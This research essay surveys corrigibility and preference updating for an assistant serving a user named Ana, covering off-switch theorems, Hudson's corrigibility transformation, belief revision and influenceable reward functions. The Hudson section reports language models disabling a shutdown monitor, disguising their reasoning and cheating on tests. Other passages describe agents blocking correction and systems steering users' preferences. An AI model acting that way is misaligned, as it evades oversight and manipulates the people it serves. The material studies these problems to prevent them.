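For a single round of the off-switch game, Nayebi proves that if the gaps between the weights are large enough, the best policy is to wait, keep the switch working and tell the truth, even when each side has private information. The single round leaves out reward tampering, but a further theorem covers longer tasks and systems that create copies of themselves. If the system learns the five terms imperfectly, its chance of failure stays below a fixed multiple of its errors. Designers no longer have to rely on the system's picture of Ana's values,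 but the system must have learned the safety terms accurately. They also can't count on checking a system after an attack, because Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary modified system will ever violate corrigibility.

The terms protect the off switch better than they protect people from being steered in conversation. A leading question, for example, contains no false statement, so the truthfulness term does not penalise it.

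### Rewarding actions as if the system had refused the update

Hudson removes the incentive in a different way, with a procedure called the corrigibility transformation, which can be applied to almost any goal. First, the designer gives the system an option to refuse any update at no cost. Paying to block updates is then pointless, because refusing is cheaper. Next, the designer rewards each action immediately, according to how well it would serve the original goal if the system refused all updates. This reward is the same whether the system actually refuses or accepts. Finally, the designer adds a small bonus, δ, for accepting:

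R(s, aᵢ) = Q(s, a₀) + δ if i = 1, and Q(s, a₀) if i = 0

Here s is the current situation and a is an action. The subscript is 1 if the system accepts updates while taking the action and 0 if it refuses them. Q is the long-run value of the action under the original goal. Applied to the assistant that counts a train trip as 1 and can block a correction for 0.1, the procedure gives these values:

| What the assistant does | Original goal | Transformed goal |
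|---|---|---|
| Lets the correction arrive and refuses it | 1 | 1 |
| Lets the correction arrive and accepts it | 0.5 | 1 + δ |
| Blocks the correction, set to refuse | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Blocks the correction, set to accept | 0.9 | 0.9 + δ |

The assistant's best choice is now to let the correction arrive and accept it. The bonus is the same whether or not an update comes, so the assistant gains nothing by provoking one. The same method would remove its reason for not asking Ana about buses, because it would value the question as though it could ignore her answer.

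Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and does not reduce performance before an update is requested. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on the system's own goals, and that the system's goal affects the world only through its actions. If the system loses nothing by blocking updates, the transformed goal gives it no reason not to, so designers have to ensure that it loses at least a little by disrupting the update channel.

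Two experiments tested the method in gridworlds, which are simple simulated worlds made of tiles. In the first, an agent had to reach a target by crossing tiles that sometimes sent a shutdown signal. Only one of the two kinds of tile was a designated channel for shutdown, but the agent could press a button to disable either kind. It was supposed to disable only the undesignated kind and accept shutdown from the other. Agents trained with the transformation usually did this, while agents trained in the standard way almost never did, and neither did agents that earned extra reward for updates or had to accept them.

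In the second experiment, the agent earned rewards for picking ripe and unripe fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update, after which the agent would pick only ripe fruit. The agent was meant to pick fruit as though updates did not exist, but to accept any update that came. The transformation came closest to producing this behaviour, though large rewards for being updated did about as well. The main difference was that agents with large update rewards, when only ripe fruit was next to them, often passed it by to look for supervised fruit, because being updated earned them more.

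Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed an intention to cheat. When told they could disable the monitor, the models did so 73 per cent of the time under the ordinary goal and 1 per cent under the transformed one. The rate at which they tried to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 per cent to almost zero. Under the transformed goal, they still tried to cheat about 92 per cent of the time, because the transformation changes only how a system treats correction.

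The transformation also doesn't specify who may send corrections. Hudson acknowledges that someone with access to a designated channel could replace a beneficial goal with one that serves private interests. A stranger with Ana's password could redirect a transformed assistant as easily as an assistant that follows Success.

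## Stability over a long series of corrections

An assistant that works for Ana for years will receive hundreds of corrections, and a method that handles each one sensibly can still handle the series badly. In *Applying Maxi-adjustment to Adaptive Information Filtering Agents*, Lau, ter Hofstede and Bruza (2000) used AGM revision for information-filtering programs because these have to keep revising their beliefs about what their users want.

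Stability can mean three things here. The assistant should keep the beliefs that a correction does not affect, so a remark about buses should not change its picture of Ana's taste in hotels. It should reach the same picture regardless of the order in which the evidence arrives. And the picture should eventually settle on what she really prefers. An assistant can meet the first two conditions without meeting the third. If it never changed its mind, it would keep every belief and the order of the evidence would not matter, but its picture would match her real preferences only by luck.

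### Why AGM barely constrains a second revision

The AGM postulates determine which situations rank highest in the plausibility order after a remark. Booth and Meyer (2006) point out in *Admissible and Restrained Revision* that the postulates do not restrict the rest of the new order, which determines what the assistant will believe after the next remark that contradicts its picture of human values. Friedman and Halpern note that if a second remark is compatible with the picture after the first, the result is the same as revising by both together. If the second remark contradicts that picture, the postulates allow almost any result that includes the remark.

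In *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, Darwiche and Pearl (1997) concluded that AGM permits improper responses to sequences of observations, and added four postulates. Let E be the assistant's whole plausibility order, Bel(E) the belief set determined by E, A the earlier remark, and B the later one.

| Postulate | In symbols | Effect of A on the order |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | If B implies A, then Bel(E * A * B) = Bel(E * B) | Situations where A is true keep their order among themselves. |
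| C2 | If B implies ¬A, then Bel(E * A * B) = Bel(E * B) | Situations where A is false keep their order among themselves. |
| C3 | If A ∈ Bel(E * B), then A ∈ Bel(E * A * B) | If a situation where A is true ranked above one where A is false, it stays above. |
| C4 | If ¬A ∉ Bel(E * B), then ¬A ∉ Bel(E * A * B) | If a situation where A is true ranked at least level with one where A is false, it stays at least level. |

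C2 works well for correcting slips of the tongue. Under C2, if Ana says she prefers the bus to the train and then says the opposite, the assistant ends up with the beliefs it would have had if she had made only the second remark.

C2 works less well when one message contains two pieces of information. Suppose the assistant believes that Ana doesn't want breakfast at her hotel and has no view on whether she likes trains. She writes that she likes trains and wants breakfast, then writes again to say that she doesn't like trains. The second message contradicts the first as a whole, so C2 requires the assistant to respond as if she had never sent the first. The assistant goes back to believing that she doesn't want breakfast, although she took back only the part about trains. Parikh's condition, which protects beliefs unrelated to the new information, would forbid this.

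The example also shows why the postulates have to apply to plausibility orders rather than belief sets. Suppose a second assistant started out believing Ana does want breakfast. If both assistants have beliefs only about these two preferences, her message gives them the same belief set. C2 still requires them to disagree about breakfast after the addition, and a function that takes only a belief set as input cannot return both answers. Freund and Lehmann pointed out that C2 is inconsistent with AGM, and Friedman and Halpern explain that the conflict disappears once revision operates on states richer than belief sets.

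### Natural, restrained and lexicographic revision

Three well-known methods satisfy the four postulates. Each puts the most plausible situations where A is true at the top, and they differ in what they do with the others:

- Natural revision leaves the others in their old order.
- Restrained revision also leaves them in their old order, except that where a situation with A true was level with one with A false, the one with A true now ranks higher.
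- Lexicographic revision moves every situation where A is true above every situation where A is false, and keeps the old order within each group.

Of the revision methods the postulates allow, natural revision changes the order the least and lexicographic revision the most. Booth and Meyer introduced restrained revision as a cautious method that avoids some of natural revision's faults.

All three give different results in Ana's case. After her six choices, the assistant's order has train, plane, bus at the top, bus, plane, train at the bottom, and the other four rankings tied in between. She then says, in three separate remarks, that she prefers the bus to the plane, the bus to the train, and the plane to the train. The table abbreviates each ranking by its initials, so BTP means bus, train, plane, and it lists the most plausible ranking first.

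| Method | Order after "bus over plane" and "bus over train" | Picture after "plane over train" |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | BTP, TBP, TPB, then PTB and PBT level, BPT | plane first, no view on train against bus |
| Restrained | BTP, TBP, TPB, PBT, PTB, BPT | plane, bus, train |
| Lexicographic | BTP, BPT, PBT, TBP, TPB, PTB | bus, plane, train |

After two remarks, all three methods give the same belief set, with the ranking bus, train, plane. After the third, "plane over train", they give three different belief sets. Only lexicographic revision keeps everything Ana said. Restrained revision keeps "bus over train" but reverses "bus over plane". Natural revision leaves the assistant believing what it would have believed if the third remark had been her only one. The assistant now ranks the plane above the bus, although Ana said the opposite and never took it back.

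Jin and Thielscher, in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, object that AGM and the Darwiche-Pearl postulates together still allow methods that cancel all newly acquired information as soon as something contradicts the current beliefs. They and Booth and Meyer independently proposed the same remedy, which Jin and Thielscher call Independence:

If ¬A ∉ Bel(E * B), then A ∈ Bel(E * A * B)

One condition for stability is that an earlier remark must survive a later one that would not have ruled it out on its own. Suppose a person says "bus over train" and then "plane over train". The second remark alone would have left the bus and the train undecided, so "bus over train" should survive. Restrained and lexicographic revision satisfy this condition, but natural revision does not.

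The order of the remarks matters too. If Ana makes the same three remarks in reverse, natural revision puts the plane last instead of first, and restrained revision gives bus, train, plane. Lexicographic revision gives bus, plane, train either way, because the remarks are consistent with one another. If she said "bus over train" ten times and then misspoke once, an assistant using any of the three methods would believe the mistaken remark.

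Lexicographic revision can also give recent information too much weight. Suppose Ana says she likes window seats, and a colleague then says that if she does, she will want the panoramic carriage. Ana then says she doesn't want that carriage. Lexicographic revision ranks the colleague's newer rule above her older statement, so the assistant concludes that she doesn't like window seats. Restrained revision keeps her statement and drops the rule. Booth and Meyer argue against lexicographic revision with an example of the same form, about a red animal in a wildlife park.

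Darwiche and Pearl give an example that favours the opposite policy. In it, we believe that exactly one of John and Mary committed a murder, then receive persuasive evidence against John, and then persuasive evidence against Mary. We would then clear John under restrained revision, but conclude that both were involved under lexicographic revision. Darwiche and Pearl find the second conclusion more sensible.

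Even natural revision is sometimes right. Suppose the assistant believes that Ana is travelling with her mother, hears that Ana wants a quiet carriage, and then learns that her mother isn't coming. Natural revision accepts new information only under current conditions, so it drops the belief that Ana wants a quiet carriage. That is correct if she wanted it for her mother's sake, but wrong if she always wants one. Liberatore (2023), in *Natural revision is contingently-conditionalized revision*, uses a similar pair of stories to argue that no method can be right in both cases if it receives the same three sentences. The remedy is a more exact sentence, such as "if her mother is travelling, Ana wants a quiet carriage".

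The same is true of the message about trains and breakfast. If the assistant enters it as two sentences, lexicographic and natural revision both keep the sentence about breakfast when Ana takes back the one about trains. Restrained revision keeps it only if the assistant enters it first. The result therefore depends partly on how the assistant records what people say, as well as on the revision method. Booth and Chandler report in *The Irreducibility of Iterated to Single Revision* that the field remains split on how to handle sequences of changes.

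### Which pictures a method can reach

Postulates restrict individual revisions. Liberatore (2025), in *Iterated belief revision*, asks instead which plausibility orders a method can reach through some series of revisions. Four of the abilities he defines matter most here:

| A method is | if some series of revisions can |
|---|---|
| learnable | turn the flat order, in which all situations are level, into any other order |
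| plastic | turn any order into any other order except the flat one |
| equating | make any two situations equally plausible |
| dogmatic | produce an order with just two levels, with any chosen set of situations at the top and all others equally disbelieved |

Natural, restrained and lexicographic revision are all learnable, so an assistant that starts with no opinions about Ana could come to hold any picture of her. None of these methods is equating, because they can split a level of the order but never merge two. Therefore, none is plastic or dogmatic.

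After Ana's first two remarks, both restrained and lexicographic revision have put each of the six rankings on its own level. Whatever she says next, a single ranking will come out on top, so the assistant will have a complete opinion about trains, planes and buses. Further revision can change that opinion but cannot make the assistant suspend judgement again. Contraction could restore the doubt, because it adds rankings to the top level.

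A dogmatic state, in Liberatore's sense, is easy to overturn despite its name. Suppose the assistant is in such a state, with the ranking bus, train, plane at the top and the other five rankings level below. If Ana says that she prefers the train to the bus, the three rankings that fit her remark rise to the top together. The assistant then believes only that she prefers the train to the bus. It has forgotten that she ranked the plane last, because none of the other five rankings was placed above the rest. Full meet revision, which keeps only the new remark when it contradicts earlier beliefs, can produce such states but is not learnable.

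Permanent resistance to correction comes from a different method, radical revision, which can treat the least plausible situations as impossible. No later remark can make them possible again. An assistant that had ruled out Ana's true ranking this way could never learn it from her corrections, just as a Bayesian assistant couldn't if it had given that ranking probability zero.

Some methods are plastic, including severe revision, which erases distinctions between situations as it proceeds. In Liberatore's proof, the method first removes all previous beliefs and then builds the new order level by level. As he notes, this can take many revisions even when the new order differs only slightly from the old one. The proof also shows only that a suitable series of revisions exists, and Ana's remarks need not follow that series.

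A method that satisfies Success and ignores logical truths can never return to the flat order. An assistant using such a method could never go back to complete ignorance about Ana, even after discovering that all its records belonged to another customer.

### Whether the picture settles on the truth

In 1999 Kevin Kelly showed that strict forms of minimal change can substantially restrict what a reasoner can learn (recounted in Aravanis 2025, *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*). Kelly called this limitation inductive amnesia. A reasoner that has it can predict future observations only if it forgets past ones.

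*Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision* (Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, 2019) compares belief revision methods by testing whether a learner using them can find the truth. The learner starts with a set of possible situations, ordered by plausibility. It then receives an endless stream of true observations, which eventually includes every truth it could observe. It succeeds if, from some point on, it believes in the actual situation alone.

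Lexicographic revision and conditioning, which deletes every situation that an observation contradicts, can both pass this test on every problem that any method can solve, given a suitable starting order. Natural revision, which this literature calls minimal revision, fails on some of those problems whatever the starting order.

The counterexample needs only three situations: Ana enjoys only trains, only buses, or both. The assistant's only evidence is her praise after trips she enjoyed. If "both" starts out at least as plausible as "only trains", praise for trains will never rule it out, so the assistant cannot settle on "only trains" when that is the truth. The same is true of "only buses", so "both" has to start out less plausible than the other two. But if Ana does enjoy both, natural revision moves the assistant to "only trains" or "only buses" with each piece of praise, and the assistant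 never settles on "both". With lexicographic revision, it does so once she has praised one trip of each kind.

In *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025) show that natural revision does better when the evidence is richer. It can learn the truth in every problem where some finite set of observations would settle the answer. That includes every problem with finitely many possibilities in which the learner can observe negative facts as well as positive ones. If Ana also reported the trips she disliked, the assistant could start by treating all the possibilities as equally plausible and wait for her reports to eliminate all but one.

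For a problem with four possibilities (Ana likes trains or not, and buses or not), Baccini and colleagues find that natural revision is guaranteed to succeed only if the assistant starts out treating all four as equally plausible. A designer who knew that most customers like trains, and set the assistant to treat those possibilities as more plausible from the start, would lose the guarantee.

Errors cause further trouble. Suppose Ana likes trains and dislikes buses. The assistant starts by treating every combination of preferences as equally plausible, then mishears her twice, recording first that she likes buses and then that she dislikes trains. She corrects it about trains, and from then on says only that she dislikes buses. Natural revision leaves the assistant with no view on trains, however often she repeats this, although she never contradicted her correction. One more remark about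 trains would fix the problem, but the test doesn't guarantee that she makes one. Conditioning fails as well, because the first error deletes the true situation.

Lexicographic revision passes even this harder test, in which the stream contains finitely many errors and later observations correct each one. After a correction, the order is the same as if the error had never occurred. But people keep making errors. If Ana keeps misstating her preference between buses and trains one time in ten, a lexicographic assistant will adopt each misstatement and be wrong after about a tenth of her remarks.

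### Order and convergence under Bayesian updating

A Bayesian assistant can cope with slips that never stop, provided its model allows for them. If Ana's reward function R stays fixed and her remarks D₁ to Dₙ are independent once R is given, then:

P(R | D₁, …, Dₙ) ∝ P(R) × P(D₁ | R) × … × P(Dₙ | R)

The product is the same in any order, so the order of her remarks makes no difference. If one remark can affect the next in the model, perhaps because people grow careless in a long conversation, the order in which she made them can matter. Even then, the order in which the assistant reads the records makes no difference if they are dated.

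This holds only if the assistant multiplies by likelihoods. Suppose the designer instead specifies the probability that should result from each message, such as 90 per cent for "bus over train" after one message and 20 per cent after another. The assistant then ends with the probability specified for the last message.

Before any new evidence arrives, the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each is, equals the prior:

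Σₒ P(o) P(R | o) = Σₒ P(R and o) = P(R)

After Ana's six choices, the assistant gives "bus over train" a probability of 0.27 per cent. She has a 10.2 per cent chance of saying next that she prefers the bus, which would raise the figure to 2.4 per cent, and an 89.8 per cent chance of saying the opposite, which would lower it to 0.03 per cent. The average of these two figures, weighted by their chances, is again 0.27 per cent. For ordinary evidence, Bayesian updating therefore meets Armstrong's condition for value learners, that nothing should shift their values in a direction they can predict.

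Bayesian updating also limits how much the assistant should expect to change its mind. If a claim starts with probability p, the squares of all later changes in that probability add up, on average, to at most p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25. A single swing from 10 to 90 per cent contributes 0.64. Such a swing can happen, but an assistant whose picture of human values repeatedly swings this far has good reason to suspect its model.

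If the model is right and gives the truth some probability, the posterior concentrates on the truth, as long as the evidence can distinguish it from the alternatives. Under misspecification, it usually concentrates on something else. Robert Berk showed in 1966 that, under fairly general conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses whose predictions are closest to the true frequencies, meaning those that minimise:

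Σₒ P*(o) log [P*(o) / P(o | R)]

Here P*(o) is the true probability of an observation and P(o | R) is the probability that hypothesis R gives it.

In the earlier case, Ana prefers the bus when alone and the train with her mother, but the assistant doesn't record who is travelling. Of her next hundred remarks, 60 favour the bus and 40 the train. If the assistant assumes an error rate of 10 per cent, each of the 20 extra remarks for the bus multiplies the odds by nine. Starting from even odds, it ends up more than 10¹⁹ to one in favour of the bus, and it is wrong on every trip with her mother. The assumed rate implies about ten errors, not 40, but Bayes' rule only compares the listed hypotheses with each other, so the odds don't show that all of them fit badly.

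If her remarks split evenly in the long run, neither hypothesis is closer to the truth, and the assistant never settles on either. In a hundred remarks, it would not be unusual for one hypothesis to get ten more than the other, and that surplus produces odds of about 3.5 billion to one in its favor. The assistant could be almost certain one year that she prefers the bus and almost certain of the opposite the next.

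### Too rigid or too changeable

Ana's three remarks about buses, planes and trains contradicted every comparison in the assistant's original ranking. Lexicographic revision reversed the whole ranking at once. With the 10 per cent error rate, a Bayesian assistant would still be 80 per cent sure of the original ranking (train, plane, bus), and would give the complete reversal a probability of about 0.1 per cent. Ana would have to make all three remarks four times before the reversal became the most probable ranking.

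That looks stubborn if she meant what she said, but accepting her remark looks gullible if she was joking. The Bayesian figure again assumes that her six choices are independent, so the charge of rigidity applies more to that assumption than to Bayes' rule. The AGM methods are harder to defend against the charge of changing too easily, because the Success postulate makes them accept every remark, whatever came before it.

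In *Iterated Belief Change as Learning*, Schwind, Inoue and colleagues also object to Success because, with noisy data, full acceptance causes a substantial change at every step. They instead use improvement operators, which accept a claim gradually. Their basic operator adds one to the rank of every situation that the input contradicts, as in the earlier example of ranking theory. Because the operator only adds, the order of Ana's remarks does not affect the result.

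Schwind and colleagues used this operator to build a classifier that also adjusts cases similar to each example. On benchmark datasets, it slightly outperformed Naive Bayes, a standard simple method. This is encouraging evidence that gradual revision can learn from data, although sorting labelled examples is easier than interpreting a person's corrections.

When an assistant counts evidence for and against a belief, the belief becomes harder to correct as supporting evidence accumulates. If the assistant has seen Ana choose the train over the plane 300 times, she has to contradict that preference more than 300 times before the assistant believes the opposite. A designer could cap the firmness of any belief so that, say, five contrary remarks in a row were always enough, but this would make the order of the evidence matter again. Five remarks for the bus followed by five for the train would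 leave the assistant believing "train over bus", and the same ten remarks with the two groups swapped would leave it believing the reverse. The same argument works for any fixed number, so no method can both ignore the order of the evidence and guarantee that a set number of consistent corrections will change the assistant's belief.

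## Telling a corrected mistake from a changed objective

When Ana says she would rather take a bus than a train, she may be correcting a mistake the assistant has made all along, or she may have changed her mind. Her next trip could be by bus either way, but only a correction would mean that the assistant was also wrong about what she wanted on earlier trips.

| | The assistant was wrong all along | Ana has changed |
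|---|---|---|
| Her three train bookings | They need another explanation, such as an employer who paid only for trains. | They showed what she wanted at the time. |
| Train trips the assistant booked for her | They were errors. | They were right when she took them. |
| Old evidence about trains and buses | It still counts, once the assistant has reinterpreted it. | It counts only for the period before the change. |
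| The rule that repeated choice shows preference | It is less reliable for Ana than it seemed. | It is as reliable as before. |

The difference in the last row has the widest effects. If the rule failed for trains, the assistant should also doubt what it inferred from her hotel bookings, but if she changed her mind about trains, it can keep its beliefs about hotels.

### Revision and update

Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon made the logical version of this distinction in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992). Revision changes beliefs to fit new information about a world that has stayed the same, while update changes them because the world has changed, as when a company raises Joe's salary by 5 per cent and has to enter the new figure in its database. Katsuno and Mendelzon argue that the AGM postulates must be drastically modified to describe update.

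The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a table that has either a book or a magazine on it, but not both. Similarly, suppose a form from Ana's last trip shows that she wanted exactly one of two extras, a window seat or a meal, but the scan is too blurred to show which. A colleague then tells the assistant that Ana wants the window seat.

If the colleague is reading from the original form, the assistant should revise its beliefs and conclude that Ana does not want the meal. If the colleague is describing what Ana wants now, the assistant should update its beliefs instead. Ana may have wanted the meal when she filled in the form, and wanting a window seat since then would not be a reason for her to stop wanting the meal.

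The two operations reach these results by treating the possible situations differently:

| Situation the form allows | After revision | After update |
|---|---|---|
| window seat, no meal | window seat, no meal | window seat, no meal |
| meal, no window seat | ruled out | window seat and meal |
| What the assistant believes | She wants the window seat and not the meal. | She wants the window seat, and may or may not want the meal. |

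Revision uses one plausibility order for the belief set as a whole and keeps the most plausible situations in which the new sentence is true. Update starts from each situation the assistant considers possible, finds the nearest one in which the new sentence is true, and collects the results. Writing [K] for the situations compatible with the belief set K, and K ⋄ A for the update of K by A:

[K ⋄ A] = the union, over every w in [K], of the A-situations nearest to w

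*A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision* (Bonanno, 2024) compares the postulates for the two operations and finds that most are the same. The main difference in Ana's example is Vacuity, which requires an assistant that revises to keep all its beliefs when new information is compatible with them. Update requires only that information the assistant already believed should change nothing. Both operations satisfy Success, which requires the assistant to believe the new information, so an assistant that updates will believe a slip of the tongue as readily as one that revises.

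The sentence itself does not show which operation to use. In Bonanno's example, someone believes that the lights in two rooms are either both on or both off. If a photograph shows the light on in the second room, the person has reason to believe that both are on. If the person instead sees a robot enter that room and trigger the motion sensor that turns on the light, they also learn that the second light is on, but this gives them no reason to believe that the first is.

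Before Ana's remark about buses, the assistant considered only one ranking possible: train, plane, bus. Update therefore has only one situation to start from, and it returns the same new picture as revision if both use the same measure of closeness. Neither picture includes what she preferred last month, which the assistant needs to know to judge its old bookings.

### Putting dates on preferences

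One remedy, which Katsuno and Mendelzon also proposed, is to attach a time to each sentence. "Ana preferred the train in March" and "Ana prefers the bus in June" do not conflict. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, show that when every sentence carries a time, update comes very close to AGM revision. It fails only the AGM requirement that the plausibility order compare all possible histories with each other. They conclude that much of the difference between the two operations comes from the language used to describe events. Revision requires sentences whose truth doesn't change, and they note that Bayesian updating makes similar assumptions.

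Even with dated sentences, the assistant must decide which history is most plausible. Without dates, revision assumes that Ana's preferences have been constant, so any conflict shows that an old belief was false. Update instead assumes that the old belief was true and her preferences have since changed. If a database places Table 7 in Office 1 and then receives the entry "Table 7 is in Office 2", update treats the first entry as correct when it was made and concludes that somebody moved the table. A designer who builds either assumption into the assistant decides in advance whether a conflicting remark from Ana corrects a mistake or reports a change.

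Friedman and Halpern also show that update dates unusual events as late as possible, so it always explains an observation by a recent change. Suppose the assistant believes that Ana likes trains and holds a rail pass. It learns in March that she has given up the pass, and in June that she prefers the bus. In March, update changes only the belief about the pass, because nothing yet requires more. In June, it treats her change of preference as recent. A friend would probably guess that she had stopped liking trains by March and gave up the pass for that reason. If so, the assistant would misread any train trips she took in April, perhaps because no bus was running, as evidence that she still liked trains.

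Both operations also assume that an observation carries no information beyond its content. Friedman and Halpern give the example of a trekker in Nepal who sees that it is raining in Boston, and so also learns that Nepal has cable television. Similarly, if Ana says "I now want a window seat after all", she implies that she did not want one before. The blurred form must then have said "meal", so she now wants both extras, unless she has also stopped wanting the meal. Updating only by "Ana wants a window seat" does not lead to this conclusion.

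### When Ana has learned a new fact

Ana might also ask for something different without any change in what she cares about. In *From Belief Change to Preference Change*, Lang and van der Torre describe a diner who wants to eat a plate of sushi, learns that the fish is old, and no longer wants it. Their model ranks the possible situations by how plausible they are and, separately, by how much the diner likes them. The diner likes eating fresh sushi most, then not eating, then eating old sushi.

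The model determines whether the diner prefers eating to not eating by comparing the most plausible situation of each kind. Before the news, eating most plausibly means eating fresh sushi, so the diner prefers to eat. The news changes only the plausibility order, so that eating now most plausibly means eating old sushi and the diner prefers not to eat.

Ana's remark would fit this pattern if she had read that track repairs will delay the trains all month. She would still rank a punctual train above a bus, and a bus above a late train. Her old bookings were not mistakes, and the assistant should return to trains when the repairs end, without waiting for her to ask. If it knows that the railway has cancelled the repairs, it should tell her before booking a bus. Neither step would be appropriate if she had stopped liking trains.

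Lang and van der Torre contrast the sushi example with one from Hansson, in which someone grows tired of one brand of mustard and starts to like another. No new fact explains the shift, so the preference order itself has to change. Of the two examples, this is the one an assistant should count as a change in basic values.

The boundary depends on what the designer chose to represent. If the sushi model had a sentence for eating but none for freshness, the diner's order of liking would have to change too. An assistant that records only "train" and "bus" would therefore log the track repairs as a change in Ana's values. Another example is a woman who puts price before quality when looking for a flat, wins ten million dollars in a lottery, and then puts quality first. Lang and van der Torre classify this as a change in the world or a change in taste, depending on whether the model includes her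 as part of the world.

In Lang and van der Torre's model, if expected news leaves the plausibility order unchanged, as in natural revision, only surprising facts can shift preferences in this way. An assistant could then look for a surprise whenever Ana changed her request. This wouldn't be reliable under lexicographic revision, where even expected news can reorder the situations, change the most plausible version of an option and so reverse a preference.

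### A preference that can drift

A Bayesian assistant can allow for change by treating Ana's reward function as a hidden state. If Rₜ is her reward function at time t, the assistant handles each remark in two steps:

P(Rₜ | D₁, …, Dₜ₋₁) = Σ_R′ P(Rₜ | Rₜ₋₁ = R′) × P(Rₜ₋₁ = R′ | D₁, …, Dₜ₋₁)

P(Rₜ | D₁, …, Dₜ) ∝ P(Dₜ | Rₜ) × P(Rₜ | D₁, …, Dₜ₋₁)

The first step allows for the possibility that she has changed since her last remark, and the second takes in the new one.

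This example keeps the six possible rankings, the six old choices and the 10 per cent error rate, but adds a 10 per cent chance before each statement that Ana's ranking is replaced by one picked at random from the six. After the old choices, "bus over train" has a probability of 0.27 per cent. The possibility of a change raises this to 5.2 per cent before she speaks, because three of the six rankings put the bus above the train. Her remark then multiplies the odds by nine, which raises the probability to 33 per cent.

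| Statements of "bus over train" | Fixed ranking | 1% chance of change | 10% chance of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 6.5% | 33% |
| 2 | 18% | 40% | 83% |
| 3 | 67% | 86% | 97% |

This model also separates Ana's present preference from her past one. After two statements, the assistant is 83 per cent sure that she prefers the bus now, and 96 per cent sure that she preferred the train when she made the six choices. If the model assumed that her ranking was fixed, the assistant would have to give the same answer for both times.

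The balance between "wrong all along" and "changed" depends heavily on whether the assistant treats the six old choices as independent or counts each set of three as a single observation. After Ana's first remark, the possible explanations have these probabilities:

| Explanation | Six independent choices | Each set of three counts once |
|---|---|---|
| She misspoke and prefers the train | 67% | 31% |
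| She used to prefer the train and has changed | 32% | 15% |
| She preferred the bus all along | 1.6% | 54% |

Neither AGM revision nor Katsuno and Mendelzon's update weighs the explanations in this way. But the Bayesian figures are only as accurate as the assumed rates of error and change, and one remark reveals almost nothing about either rate. A longer record helps because people usually correct a slip in their next remark, while a real change lasts.

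### The cost in stability

An assistant that expects change must also expect its knowledge to go out of date. Under the 10 per cent model, Ana could say "train over bus" a thousand times, and the assistant would still be no more than 94 per cent sure of it just before her next remark. One contrary statement would then raise "bus over train" to 35 per cent, and a second to 84 per cent. Two contrary remarks in a row are always enough to reverse the belief, so it does not keep getting harder to correct with every supporting observation.

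Two slips in a row are also enough to mislead the assistant. If Ana's ranking never changes but she misspeaks a tenth of the time, the assistant will favour the wrong option after about one remark in fifty, however many remarks it has already received. An assistant that assumed a fixed ranking would almost stop making such errors. But if her ranking did change, this assistant would take much longer to adjust, because it would need about as many new remarks as it had old ones.

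Beliefs also fade when nobody mentions them. Suppose Ana's next ten statements are about hotels and carry no information about transport. The assistant's confidence that she prefers the plane to the bus would fall from 99.7 to 67 per cent. A designer could reduce this by giving different preferences different rates of change. *Constructive Alignment* describes preferences as layered, from immediate wants to comparatively persistent values. A wish for a snack might therefore drift within hours, and a commitment to avoid flying over years.

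Random replacement also describes many real changes poorly. *Constructive Alignment* cites models of gradual drift and of abrupt switches, along with evidence that people often plan to wait for a larger reward and then take a smaller, immediate one. Ana might ask on Sunday for Friday's early train, then ask on Thursday night for a later one. If she does this every week, the assistant should learn the pattern instead of recording a new change of mind each time.

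### When the assistant causes the change

The drift model so far treats change as something that happens to Ana independently of the assistant. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. In their model, the chance of moving from one reward function to another depends on what the AI system does:

P(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

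Here s is the state of the world, a is the system's action, and θ is the person's cognitive state, which determines their current reward function.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. He values the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a believer who values each later showing at +100. A system that scores every step by Bob's preferences at that step breaks even after two showings and gains from the third onwards. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time implicitly pursue this objective.

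An assistant that followed Ana's every change of mind could have the same incentive if it planned ahead. If buses rarely sell out, a customer who likes buses is easier to satisfy, so it would pay to make her one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose instead, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical:

| Objective | Preferences used to judge each step | Main problem |
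|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | those the person has at that step | rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | those the person ends up with | ignores objections the person had earlier |
| Initial reward | those the person started with | can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | those the person would have had without the system | gives up on helping people improve on that course |
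| Constrained real-time reward | current ones, provided the system leaves their natural course unchanged | often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | current ones, looking one step ahead | still allows clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | one set that the designer considers correct | somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous desirability | all those the person could come to have, each of which must rate the system at least as good as inaction | often permits only inaction |

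The initial-reward objective keeps to Ana's original preferences, but that doesn't guarantee the system won't steer her. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences would push him into poetry, which changes his preferences, and would then keep him there against his new wishes.

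Carroll and colleagues judge whether a system has influenced someone by comparing how the person's preferences develop with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. The assistant observes only what actually happens. It could estimate the alternative from similar customers who book without an assistant, but "doing nothing" would still be hard to define for a program that Ana consults every week.

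The assistant can change what Ana wants just by trying to find out. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that the wording of a question affects the preference people express, and that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. If the assistant always lists the bus first and Ana takes it a few times, she may come to like buses partly as a result.

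### Which changes deserve to be followed

Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. An assistant that revises or updates by her latest statement will order the food, because revision and update both satisfy the Success postulate. A Bayesian assistant can estimate the probability that she now wants fast food, but even if it were certain that she did, that would not settle whether it should still follow her earlier request.

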